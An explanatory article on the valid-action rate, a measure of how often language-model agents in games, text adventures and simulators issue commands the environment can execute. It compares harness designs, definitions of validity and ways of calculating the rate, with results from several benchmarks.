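# Valid-action rate as a measure of reliability for language-model agents in games and simulators

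## How a language model acts in a game or simulator

The valid-action rate measures how often a language model, when it plays a game or operates a simulator, issues a command that the environment can carry out. Researchers use it as one indicator of reliability for language-model agents, which act over many steps, with each action changing the situation in which they choose the next. The measure is needed because a language model writes text that may contain a legal move, an illegal move, or no move at all, whereas a conventional chess program picks from a list of legal moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an account of a competition between such agents at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, formally defines a player's action space as every string of text the model can generate. The moves that the game accepts at any moment are a subset of that space.

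The environments range from board games and text adventures to simulated households and online shops, but the setup is much the same in all of them. The environment is the program that holds the game's state and applies its rules. The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. It sends the model each observation, reads the model's output, passes the action to the environment and keeps the log.

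### One turn in a kitchen

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a toolkit that generates text adventures, and uses the example of a kitchen with a table and a fridge that has an apple in it. Suppose the fridge is open. A turn begins when the environment prints a description of the room. The harness sends this description to the model, usually with the rules and some record of earlier turns, and asks for an action. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "take apple from fridge". Whatever the model writes at the end is its proposed action, even if nothing can execute it.

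A harness has to find the command in the model's reply, and harnesses do this in different ways. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text adventures, requires the model to reply with a structured block that has one field for reasoning and one for the action. In *CAST* (2026), a study that trains agents on puzzle games, the harness reads only the last specially marked block in the reply. The harness in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) is more lenient. It searches the reply for the name of any known action, then tries a list of synonyms, so that "jump" becomes "up".

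The environment then checks the command against the rules. In the kitchen example, the rule for taking food out of a container has four conditions: the player is in the room, the container is in the same room, the container is open, and the food is inside it. All four are met, so the environment deletes the fact that the apple is in the fridge and adds the fact that the apple is in the player's inventory. It then prints a new description, which begins the next turn.

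The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, loses, or runs out of steps. *TALES*, a suite of text adventures (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), allows 100 steps per game, while *CAST* allows 30 turns for a household task. A single reply can also cover several steps. *Witness*, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets the model send up to 16 actions at once, and the game runs the sequence before the model sees the board again.

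### Where a command can fail

In the open fridge example, the model might write only that the apple seems important and that it would be wise to secure it early. This reply contains no command, so the harness has nothing to pass on. An output that the harness cannot read as a command is called a malformed action. Whether an output is readable depends partly on the harness. If a reply names a good move in plain prose, outside the required block, a strict harness will reject it but a lenient one may accept it.

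If the model writes "defrost fridge" in the correct format, the harness extracts the two words and passes them to the game's parser, the component that matches a player's words against the game's commands. TextWorld produces its games in Inform 7, a language for writing text adventures. The Inform 7 manual page *Printing a parser error* gives a typical reply to an unknown verb: "That's not a verb I recognise." The parser has more than twenty such messages for different kinds of failure.

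An inadmissible action is a readable command that the rules or the current state do not allow. For example, "take sandwich from table" is well formed and uses a verb the game knows, but it fails because there is no sandwich in the kitchen. Inform's standard message in this case is "You can't see any such thing." A command can also fail when the object is present. "Open fridge" fails if the fridge is already open, because the rule for opening requires a closed container.

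Finally, the model writes "look". The game accepts the command and prints the description of the kitchen once more. If the model has just read that description, it has spent a turn and neither the kitchen nor its own knowledge of the kitchen has changed. This is an ineffective action, one that the environment accepts but that changes nothing. (How to classify borderline cases, such as a first "look" that does bring new information, depends on the exact test of validity.)

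The agent does not always learn which of these things went wrong. Cui and colleagues note that most text-game parsers distinguish commands they cannot parse from commands they can parse but cannot carry out. The exception in their suite is *ALFWorld* (2020), a simulated household that agents often play in text alone. Its only error message is "Nothing happens", so the agent cannot tell from the message whether it used an unknown verb or named a missing object.

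In simulators that model physical actions, a legal move can still fail when it is carried out. In the tabletop games of *Words to World* (2026), which tests models in interactive physical environments, a legal move advances the game only after the physical transfer of the pieces succeeds.

### The admissible set and the hidden part of the state

The admissible set consists of the commands that an environment would accept at a given moment. In the kitchen with the open fridge, the rules given by Côté and colleagues yield two actions that change something, closing the fridge and taking the apple. To find them, the engine searches each rule for every combination of objects, such as a container and a food, that satisfies all the rule's conditions. If the player closes the fridge, the only action left is to open it again. If the player takes the apple instead, there are four: close the fridge,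 put the apple back, put it on the table, or eat it.

The command "take apple from fridge" can be valid on one turn and invalid on the next, depending on where the apple is. A model that knows the rules perfectly but loses track of the apple will still produce invalid commands. Valid actions change during other games too. In the *MINDGAMES* version of Codenames, a word-guessing game for two teams, the guesser must name an unrevealed word on the board, so every reveal removes an option. The teammate who gives the clues has a different set of valid actions and must provide a number and one word that does not expose a hidden word.

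Some harnesses give the agent a list of valid actions, so it doesn't have to work them out. *CAST* runs ALFWorld this way, showing the admissible commands next to the description on each turn. Côté and colleagues regard any use of such a list as changing the type of game, from one where the player must compose commands to one where the player chooses among them.

A second difficulty is that the agent sees only a description of the state, not the state itself. When the fridge is closed, the text mentions the fridge but not the apple inside. Researchers call this partial observability, and in a larger household it affects most of the play. One sample game in *ALFWorld* asks the player to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. The opening text lists objects including six drawers, a countertop and two sinks, but not what is in or on them. The player opens a drawer, finds a candle, closes the drawer,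 and only then sees a cloth on the countertop. Feedback can also be ambiguous. As Côté and colleagues point out, the game may reply "Taken" whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, so the agent cannot tell from the latest message alone what it is holding.

An agent in this position has to rely on earlier turns. *TIDE* (2026), a study of how agents improve during a task, tested 17 models with the full record of the game and then with only the task and the current observation. It scored them from 0 to 100 by how many tasks they solved and how early. Without the record, DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 59.0 to zero in ALFWorld, and no model scored above 1.2 there. But in FrozenLake, where the agent sees the whole grid, removing the record lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by less than four points and raised Phi-4-reasoning's from 48.8 to 70.7.

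The harness controls how much of this record the model gets. In *CAST*, the model sees every earlier observation and all of its own reasoning. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six game environments, kept the last 16 observations. Under such a limit, a model that closed the fridge twenty turns ago may have no record of doing so. If it issues an invalid command as a result, the harness is partly the cause.

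### What the harness does with an invalid action

Someone must decide beforehand what happens when a command fails. The few main options differ in what the agent loses.

| Response | What happens | Does it use a step of the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | The state stays as it was, and the agent reads why the command failed | Usually yes |
| Allow a retry | The harness asks again within the same turn | Usually no |
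| Play a fallback action | The harness plays something else, such as waiting or a default move | Yes |
| End the turn | Play moves on and the agent has done nothing | Yes |
| Declare a forfeit | The agent loses the game because of the invalid action | The game is over, whatever budget remains |
| Drop the action without a word | The harness discards or replaces the action and gives the agent no notice | Varies between harnesses |

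In *CAST*, an illegal or unreadable action leaves the board unchanged, uses up one turn and returns a line of corrective feedback. Ten such errors in a household task would use up a third of the agent's available turns. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of games in which the player must discover a hidden rule, the harness instead prompts the agent again within the same turn if its output does not fit the required format. It allows up to three retries and does not record them as game turns, so an agent that needed four attempts shows the same number of turns as an agent that needed one.

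*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes a common retry procedure in which the harness adds the failed move and the referee's message (for instance, that a column in Connect Four is already full) to the transcript, then prompts the model for another move. The failed attempt is therefore still in the model's context when it chooses again.

Fallback actions keep the game going, but they are moves the model did not choose. In *BALROG*, the harness tells the agent that its action was invalid, plays a default such as doing nothing or going north, and logs the event. Ning and colleagues use a random action when the model returns none, and count it toward the limit of 300 actions per level. The lenient harness that turns "jump" into "up" plays the first action on its list if all its attempts to read the reply fail. These fallbacks can have different effects. Waiting is harmless in many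 puzzles, while a step north can lead into a monster, and a random move will occasionally be a good one.

In competitive games, models often forfeit for failing to give a valid move, though the number of failures allowed varies. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests models on Chinese chess, counts a trial as lost if it ends in an invalid or missing command. *LLM CHESS* (2025) stops a game once the model has given more than two responses from which the harness cannot obtain a valid move. *Words to World* aborts the game after three failed attempts in a row, and its rules explicitly forbid substituting a random legal move.

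The *MINDGAMES* competition handles invalid actions in nearly all the ways listed in the table, depending on the game. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, two consecutive invalid actions lose the game. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the harness replaces an invalid decision with "cooperate", and no error can end the game. In Codenames, a team that gives an illegal clue loses immediately, but some other malformed actions only forfeit its turn. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, two consecutive invalid votes eliminate the player, but the environment silently corrects an invalid action by the Detective or the Doctor. Silent corrections also make the record of play harder to interpret.

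Researchers can calculate two figures from the log of such a run. The task score, such as the win rate, success rate or progress toward the goal, measures what the agent achieved. The valid-action rate is the share of proposed actions that the harness can read as commands and the environment accepts in the current state.

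## What counts as an invalid action

A valid-action rate depends on which tests a proposed action must pass. The harness checks whether the model's output contains a command, whether the command has the required form, and whether it belongs to the set of actions the game offers. The environment then accepts or refuses the command in the current state. Comparing the state before and after can show whether the command changed anything. Few benchmarks apply all five tests, and one that stops early will count some outputs as valid that a later test would have rejected.

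The effect on the rate can be large. Suppose a model in the kitchen with the open fridge gives ten outputs. Five are commands that change something, and each of the other five fails a different test.

| Test | Output that fails it | Valid-action rate if testing stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output contain a command? | A remark that the apple seems important | 90% |
| Does the command have the required form? | "Take apple from fridge", written in a sentence outside the required block | 80% |
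| Is it in the action set? | "Defrost fridge" | 70% |
| Does the current state allow it? | "Take sandwich from table", when there is no sandwich | 60% |
| Does it change anything? | "Look", just after the game has described the kitchen | 50% |

If a valid action is one that the harness can read and the environment accepts, the rate here is 60%, and the "look" command counts as valid but ineffective. Published papers use several of the other definitions, often under the same name.

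### Tests of form and permitted controls

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser games, uses a rate that checks only whether an action is in the action set. It tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and Minesweeper. The model sees a screenshot and answers with a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its details. Some models send keyboard and mouse commands directly. Others choose from named actions such as "move forward", which the harness converts into key presses or clicks. Five models played both ways, making 18 combinations of model and interface.

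The invalid-action rate covers all of a model's runs together:

invalid-action rate = 1 − (valid actions in all runs ÷ proposed actions in all runs)

Ouyang and colleagues divide invalid actions into two categories. "No tool call" means the harness found no complete tool call in the reply. The model may have written that it should move left without requesting the move, or reasoned for so long that the reply ended halfway through the request. "Out of space" means the model requested something the game's controls do not include, such as a mouse click in a keyboard-only game, or crafting a workbench, which would take several steps and is not on the list of named actions. This category also includes requests with missing or badly formed details, which another harness might class as malformed.

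| Model | Interface | Invalid actions | No tool call | Out of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Named actions | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Named actions | 2.7% | 2.7% | under 0.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Keyboard and mouse | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Both | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Keyboard and mouse | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
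| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | Named actions | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6, Seed-1.8 | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Computer-Use, OpenAI-Computer-Use | Keyboard and mouse | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 | Named actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the 18 combinations produced no invalid actions, and only three had a rate above 0.1%. Ouyang and colleagues report an overall mean of 0.8%, although the simple average of the 18 rates is about 0.65%. They suggest that weaker models tend to forget the available actions during long interactions. Forgetting may explain the errors of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which are nearly all out of space. It fits GLM-4.6V less well, because most of that model's invalid actions are missing or broken tool calls. The interface also affects the rate. On the same tasks, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had a rate of 2.7% with named actions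 and under 0.1% with keyboard and mouse.

None of these checks depends on the current state of the game. When a model uses named actions, the harness looks up the name in a list and then checks the resulting key press or click against the permitted controls. When a model uses keyboard and mouse, the harness does only the second check. The permitted controls are fixed settings for each role in a game, such as which keys the player may press and whether clicking is allowed. The harness also treats the name "left" as the left arrow key, and it can replace a forbidden key with a permitted one that means the same thing.

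Many illegal moves can therefore pass as valid. In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles around a grid, pressing the left arrow passes every check even when no tile can move left, because the left arrow is a permitted key. Steering into a wall in Pac-Man passes for the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues describe weaker models that get stuck repeating one ineffective action, and these repetitions don't raise the invalid-action rate as long as the key is permitted. A rate of zero in GameWorld means that the model always sent a properly formed request for a permitted control. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the rate roughly this way, as an indicator of how well a model follows instructions.

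### Refusals by the environment

A harness can check whether the current state allows a command by sending the command and reading the reply. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, use this method in three text environments. In ALFWorld, they record an action as invalid if the reply is exactly "Nothing happens." In TextCraft, a Minecraft-style crafting game, a refusal begins with "Could not". For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they add a software layer that returns "Invalid action!" for every invalid operation and stores the specific reason separately.

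Wen and colleagues count an action as invalid only if the environment explicitly refuses it. Any command the environment carries out is valid, even if it does nothing to help with the task. They use the success rate and the number of steps to account for wasted effort.

This method needs few resources and no access to the game's hidden state. However, ALFWorld gives the same reply to an unknown verb and to a missing object, so the count combines commands outside the action set with commands that the current state forbids. The method also depends on exact wording. If a new version of ALFWorld dropped the full stop from its message, a harness that matches the old message would count no invalid actions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to update the code that recognises refusals whenever an environment changes its messages.

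The resulting rates are much higher than most of those in GameWorld. Wen and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks, and 16.73% of its actions were invalid without the two memory systems they propose. They also counted rejected actions in the experience they had collected from 50 training tasks in each environment. The environment rejected about 20% of actions in ALFWorld, 21% in WebShop and 31% in TextCraft.

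GPT-4o's 16.73% and GLM-4.6V's 8.3% don't show which model is more reliable, because the tasks and the tests differ. Wen and colleagues used the refused actions in ALFWorld to derive rules for predicting refusals. The rules mainly concern whether the agent's hands are free and whether it is in the right place to put, open or take something. If an agent tries to open a drawer from across the room, its command would pass a check of form and permitted actions, because the verb and the object are both real.

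By 2017, before language-model agents, researchers were already reporting percentages of invalid actions for agents that moved around simulated rooms to answer questions about what was in them. An action was invalid if, for example, the agent ran into an obstacle or reached for something too far away. People who tried the same tasks also issued invalid actions a few percent of the time, so the natural baseline for such a measure is not always zero.

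### Format errors and illegal actions as separate outcomes

Some benchmarks distinguish malformed actions from inadmissible ones. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early example for language models, tested 29 models in eight environments and classified how each run ended. A run could finish normally, exceed the amount of text the model can take in, or reach the limit on rounds. It could also end with an "invalid format", when the agent ignored the format instructions, or with an "invalid action", when the agent followed them but chose an action that was not valid.

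The balance between these two errors varied greatly across environments. The figures below are averages over all models.

| Environment | Finished normally | Invalid format | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 13.1% | 0% | 64.1% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the format errors in the database and card-game tasks to strict formatting requirements. In the household tasks, they found that models often produced actions outside the predefined set. A single "invalid" category would have made the database and household tasks look alike, since 53% of database runs and 64% of household runs ended in an error. But a clearer prompt or a more lenient parser might fix much of the formatting problem and do little about actions outside the set.

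These are percentages of runs, so they can't be compared with the action-level rates in GameWorld or ALFWorld. A household run that ended with an invalid action may have contained many valid ones. In the card game, the agent had five chances to respond in the correct format before it lost, so a single error didn't necessarily end the run. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

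More recent work makes a similar distinction for individual actions. *LLM CHESS*, for instance, separates unreadable actions from illegal moves. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents in ALFWorld and WebShop, classifies every output as malformed, inadmissible or executable. It uses both the parser's result and the environment's reply, since neither is enough alone. During training, an agent loses a small amount of reward for a malformed output but none for a well-formed command that the environment refuses.

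### Actions that change the world

The strictest test comes from research on text adventures, in which Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, define valid actions as "actions that can change the world in a particular state". They were training a program to play adventures written for people, including Zork I, and the number of possible commands was a serious obstacle. Zork I recognises 697 words, and some necessary commands are five words long, so there are 697⁵, or about 164 trillion, possible combinations. The game's parser has 237 command templates, such as "put … in …", with up to two blanks to fill. Choosing a template and filling its blanks reduces the number to 237 × 697², or about 115 million.

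Most of these commands are nonsense, and only a few have any effect in a given state. To find those few, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht used the algorithm for detecting valid actions in Jericho, a toolkit for playing text adventures. They then trained their program to favour the templates that appeared among the valid actions.

A strict definition suits a program that is searching for ways to make progress, because it gains little from commands that do nothing. The definition works less well for measuring reliability. "Look" and "inventory" are legal commands, and a player who has forgotten where the apple is would be sensible to use them, but both are invalid under a strict definition because neither moves an object or opens a door. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's program did not have to use its own turns on them. The harness ran both commands for it and used the game's save and load functions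 to keep the state the same.

The definition also requires someone to decide what belongs to "the world". If a game counts turns, or a lantern slowly runs out of power, even "look" changes something. A harness that compared every detail of the state might then count almost every command as effective. If it compared only the positions of objects, it would miss the effect of a command that unlocks a door.

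The game's messages also do not reliably show whether an action was invalid. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht give "Nothing happens" as an example of the feedback that usually identifies an action with no effect, whereas Wen and colleagues treat the same words as a refusal. In some games, a player who waves a wand may see "Nothing happens" even though the game parsed and carried out the command. A harness that relies on the message would then record the action as inadmissible when it was only ineffective.

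### Hard cases

**Legal but pointless moves.** An agent that opens and closes the fridge twenty times has issued forty valid commands. They pass even the strictest test, since each one changes the state of the fridge. No test of validity can detect this behaviour, because an action can change the world without bringing the agent closer to its goal. Doing nothing, meanwhile, is sometimes correct. In Flappy Bird, one of the case studies in GameWorld, the player flaps to steer a bird between pipes. The right action alternates between flapping and waiting, even though successive screenshots look nearly identical. The bird also keeps moving while the player waits, so simply comparing the state before and after would make the wait appear to have caused that change.

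**Commands overtaken by events.** GameWorld normally pauses the game while the model is thinking. In a separate real-time version the game keeps running, and the two models that Ouyang and colleagues tested took between 2.4 and 6.4 seconds per step. By the time a "jump" arrives, the character may already have hit the obstacle. A check of form and controls would still count the jump as valid, because it is a permitted control. But if another player takes the apple while the model is deciding to take it, an environment that checks the current state will refuse a command that was legal when the model saw the kitchen. It makes sense to count this command as invalid because the environment refused it, but the cause is delay, and the model may have understood the rules perfectly. Researchers could separate delays from rule errors by logging the state both when the model observes it and when the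 command arrives.

Harnesses differ in how they treat extra text around a command. If a model replies, "I'm hungry, so I'll take apple from fridge", a lenient harness extracts the command, while a strict one rejects the whole reply. Chen and colleagues count an output as malformed if it breaks the prescribed format or if the parser can't find an action in it, but they ignore differences in capitalization and spacing once they have extracted the command. Either policy can be reasonable, but under a strict one the rate also measures how well the model follows the format. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know how much extra text each harness ignores.

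**Timeouts.** Benchmarks differ in how they classify a model that reaches a limit. If a GameWorld model reaches its output limit while reasoning, the unfinished request counts as "no tool call", which is an invalid action. If an AgentBench model uses up its rounds, Liu and colleagues put the run in its own category, separate from invalid actions. Time limits are harder to classify. When the limit is part of the game, as in speed chess, failing to answer is a failure to act, and there is a case for counting it as an invalid action. When the limit exists only to save the researchers money, reporting timeouts separately would be clearer.

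**Failed API calls.** An API lets one program send requests to another, and "failed API call" can mean two things. The model may request a tool but leave out a required detail, which is the model's error and counts as out of space in GameWorld. Or the harness may send a request to the company that hosts the model and get no answer because the servers are down. The model has then produced no action to classify. If the harness records the empty reply as malformed, the outage will look like a decline in the model's reliability.

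**Thoughts and questions.** Some agents can think or speak on a turn instead of acting. The agent in *ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, can ask a user for help during a task. In the paper's ALFWorld examples, the reply to a thought is "OK." If thoughts count as proposed actions, they will all be valid and will raise the rate. An agent with two refusals in ten commands has a valid-action rate of 80%, but counting ten thoughts as well would raise it to 90%. Leaving thoughts out of the count avoids this, and is reasonable because they are never attempts to act in the environment.

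On a looser definition, an action is invalid if it fails to use the available context. In one of Dongre and colleagues' examples, the agent asks where to look for a tomato, and the user mentions one in the garbage can. If the agent then searched the fridge, ALFWorld and every test described so far would allow it, but the looser definition would count the search as invalid. This definition captures a real fault that the stricter tests miss, but the environment can no longer decide the question on its own, because someone has to judge what the agent should have inferred from the conversation. The results may therefore be less consistent than ALFWorld's check of whether the fridge is already open, which always gives the same answer. Two judges could disagree, for example, about whether the agent had a good reason to check the fridge first, such as already standing next to it.

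## How the rate is calculated

The usual formula adds up the valid actions from every task and divides by the total number of steps. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, writes it as:

valid-action rate = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σᵢ Tᵢ)

The benchmark has N tasks, and the agent takes Tᵢ steps on task i. The symbol wᵢⱼ is 1 if the action at step j of task i is valid in the environment, and 0 otherwise. The valid-action rate is the sum of wᵢⱼ over all steps of all tasks, divided by the total number of steps. If an agent takes four steps on one task, three of them valid, and six steps on another, all valid, its rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%.

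The formula does not define a step. If the harness prompts the model again after an invalid action, each attempt could count as a step, or the whole exchange could count as one. Adding up all the counts in the log before dividing is also a choice, and combining them in other ways can give different results.

### Pooled and averaged rates

Suppose an agent gives 10 valid actions out of 10 in one episode and 20 out of 40 in another. The pooled rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. The mean of the two episode rates, 100% and 50%, is 75%.

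The pooled rate is the share of all actions in the log that are valid. Use of this rate is appropriate for finding how many of the model's calls were wasted on invalid actions, as a proportion of the total. The mean of episode rates gives every episode equal weight, regardless of length, which makes it suitable for describing how the agent behaves on a typical task.

The pooled rate is lower here because the longer episode had the lower rate. This is common when an invalid action uses up a step but has no other penalty, since an agent that plays well finishes early and an agent that gets stuck carries on. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent in ALFWorld that repeats one invalid action until it reaches the 50-step limit. The paper's fully trained agents average 12 to 15 actions per episode, so pooling gives a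 stuck episode more than three times the weight of an average one.

If an invalid action ends the game, the effect is reversed. Suppose one episode ends when its fifth action is invalid, and another runs for 40 valid actions. The pooled rate is 98% and the mean of episode rates is 90%, because the failed episode contributes only 5 of the 45 pooled actions.

GameWorld pools its runs to calculate the valid-action rate, as Xu's formula does. But Xu calculates a related measure, the loop rate, for each task and then averages the results. The loop rate is one minus the number of distinct actions or states divided by the number of steps. Counting by actions, an agent that opens and closes the fridge twenty times has a loop rate of 95%, since it uses two distinct actions in 40 steps. If both measures appear in one results table, a long episode counts for more in the valid-action rate than in the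 loop rate.

Researchers can also average over types of position. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on prepared positions from Ludo, a board game in which dice rolls move pieces toward a finish square, and averages the illegal-move rate over categories of position. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time on average, but 43% of the time when the roll would take a piece past the finish. Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time overall, but none in three categories where the roll was a six and the choice was between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. These averages depend on how many categories of each kind the benchmark includes. The same model could have a different rate in full games, where difficult positions might be rarer or more common.

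A percentage also doesn't show the number of errors. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports that a method based on intermediate goals reduced the invalid-action rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.3% to 29.9%. At the lower rate, an agent would make about 12 invalid actions in 40 steps, which is more than the 9 or so it would make in 20 steps at the higher rate. Reporting the numbers of invalid actions and steps along with the rate lets readers see this difference and pool results from several tables.

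### Attempts and decisions

When the harness allows retries, a single decision can involve several attempts. Suppose 80% of attempts are valid, attempts are independent, and the agent gets up to three per decision. All three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so 99.2% of decisions end in a valid action. The 80% rate per attempt describes the model, while the 99.2% rate per decision also depends on the number of retries the harness allows.

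Researchers cannot calculate the attempt rate from a log that records only turns, as in FALSIFYBENCH. They also have to distinguish the model's attempts from technical repetitions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of confidence and recovery in agents, counts one "logical call" for each completion it requests from the model, so resending a request after a network failure does not add to the count.

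Real retries are rarely independent. If the harness resends the same prompt and the model always picks its most probable next word, the model will normally give the same answer, so three tries will achieve no more than one. Some positions are also harder than others. If a model always succeeds in 80% of positions and always fails in the rest, its attempt rate on first tries and its decision rate are both 80%, however many retries it gets.

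Dupty and colleagues measured what agents do after an invalid action. In ALFWorld, an invalid command uses up a step but leaves the household unchanged, so the next action is in effect a retry. One of their agents, a small model after a short training run, gave valid actions 68.0% of the time overall but only 47.2% immediately after an invalid one. Of its invalid actions, 62.5% exactly repeated a command that had already failed in the same episode.

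These figures give a rough estimate of how often three tries in a row would fail. If attempts were independent and 68.0% were valid, about 3% of decisions would fail. But only 47.2% of actions after a failure are valid, so about 78% of actions after a success must be valid to produce the overall rate of 68.0%. If the first try has a 78% chance of being valid and each retry has a 47.2% chance, about 6% of decisions would fail, twice the estimate that assumes independence.

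One failure can predict another because the position is hard, or because seeing the failed move in the transcript makes the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* separates these explanations by showing a model the same position with different records of what it tried, or with no record. The main failure message leaves out the move, so it reads "that column is already full" rather than "column 4 is full". Otherwise the move would appear twice in the failure condition and only once in the neutral condition, and the extra mention could affect the comparison.

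### Opportunities to make an error

An agent's rate of rule violations can be low because it follows the rules or because it seldom does anything they might forbid. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) distinguish these cases in *Computation, Not Memory* with a small file system in which the agent must archive unlocked log files and leave locked files alone. Background events toggle files between locked and unlocked, and the agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked.

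Mouseli and Moayedi count violations per 100 decisions and per eligible attempt, which is a command to move or delete a file that would succeed if the file were unlocked. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 400 saved decisions under several conditions. The model made 5 violations (1.25 per 100 decisions) when it could see its earlier reasoning but could not reason afresh, and 4 (1.00 per 100) when it could reason afresh but could not see its earlier reasoning.

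The two conditions look almost equal by that count, but the model made only 24 safe moves of log files without fresh reasoning, compared with 67 with it. Dividing violations by eligible attempts (violations plus safe moves) gives roughly 17% without fresh reasoning and 6% with it. An agent that only looked at the files would have no violations and no eligible attempts, so its rate would be undefined.

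### Illegal moves and lost games

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning and strategy games, reports two measures of illegal play in board games. Illegal moves per turn is the number of illegal moves divided by the number of turns the model took. The illegal-move loss rate is the share of its games that the model lost because of illegal moves. The harness supplies a list of legal moves, and a model loses this way if it gives ten illegal moves in a row within one turn.

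One turn can contain several illegal moves, so the number of illegal moves per 100 turns could in principle exceed 100, and it differs from the invalid-action rate, which is one minus the valid-action rate. If every turn ended with one legal move, 100 turns with 26.5 illegal moves would contain 126.5 attempted moves, giving an invalid-action rate of 21%.

These are some of the results for chess. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't reflect current ability, but they show how far the two measures can differ.

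| Model | Illegal moves per 100 turns | Games lost because of illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.1 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.5 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.2 | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.1 | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.7 | 5.3% |
| o1-preview | 0.0 | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B made illegal moves more often than GPT-4o-mini but lost far fewer games because of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern is good at correcting itself.

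The results for GPT-4o-mini are also strong evidence that illegal moves come in runs. If each attempt had an independent 17.2% chance of being illegal, ten in a row would occur about twice in every 100 million turns. In games of 100 turns, the model would lose about two games in a million this way, but it lost 389 in a thousand.

### Episodes without any error

Other papers count episodes that contain at least one error. *DLLM Agent* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, defines its "invalid action rate" as the share of episodes with at least one tool call that the parser cannot read. GameWorld uses the same name, but under this definition an episode with one bad call in a hundred counts as much as one with fifty.

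A small error rate per step can affect a large share of long episodes. If each action is valid with probability p, independently of the others, an episode of T steps has no invalid action with probability pᵀ. At 99% validity, about 37% of 100-step episodes contain no invalid action (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Valid actions per step | Clean 15-step episodes | Clean 50-step episodes | Clean 100-step episodes |
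|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

How much an invalid action matters depends on the harness. If one illegal move loses the game, the share of episodes without illegal moves is an upper limit on the win rate. If an invalid action only uses up one of 100 steps, an agent can take several and still finish.

When errors cluster, more episodes are clean (free of invalid actions) than the table predicts. Dupty and colleagues ran an agent trained with GiGPO, an existing method, on 128 ALFWorld episodes. Of its 1,883 actions, 37 were invalid, or about 2%. If errors were independent and every episode were of average length, about 75% of the episodes would be clean. But the 37 invalid actions occurred in only 11 episodes, one of which had eight, so 91% of the episodes were clean.

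This agent would have an invalid-action rate of 8.6% instead of 2% under the definition in *DLLM Agent*, applied to refused commands instead of unreadable ones. An agent that Dupty and colleagues trained with their own method had 41 invalid actions, only four more, but they occurred in 18 episodes, so its rate by the same definition would be 14.1%.

### Recorded states and full sessions

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) specifies which outputs enter the calculation. The benchmark uses records from a large e-commerce platform, and the model plays a shopper who can scroll, open items, add them to the cart, buy them or leave. An output scores 1 if the harness can read it as an action that can be carried out in the current state, which includes finding any item it refers to, and 0 otherwise.

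The denominator includes every output. An output scores 0 if it is unreadable or if the harness replaces it with a fallback action, even though the fallback runs successfully. Excluding these outputs from the denominator would raise the rate.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the rate in two settings. In Replay, the model receives the recorded state at each step of a real customer's session and proposes the next action. The next state comes from the record, whatever the model proposes. In Rollout, the model's actions determine the next state, until the session ends or reaches a limit. The table gives results for five of the nine shopper simulators they tested on single sessions, all built on the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B.

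| Simulator | Valid actions in Replay | Valid actions in Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | 99.6% | 81.9% |
| RecAgent | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| OPTD | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Shop-R1 | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| A/B Agent | 41.1% | 63.0% |

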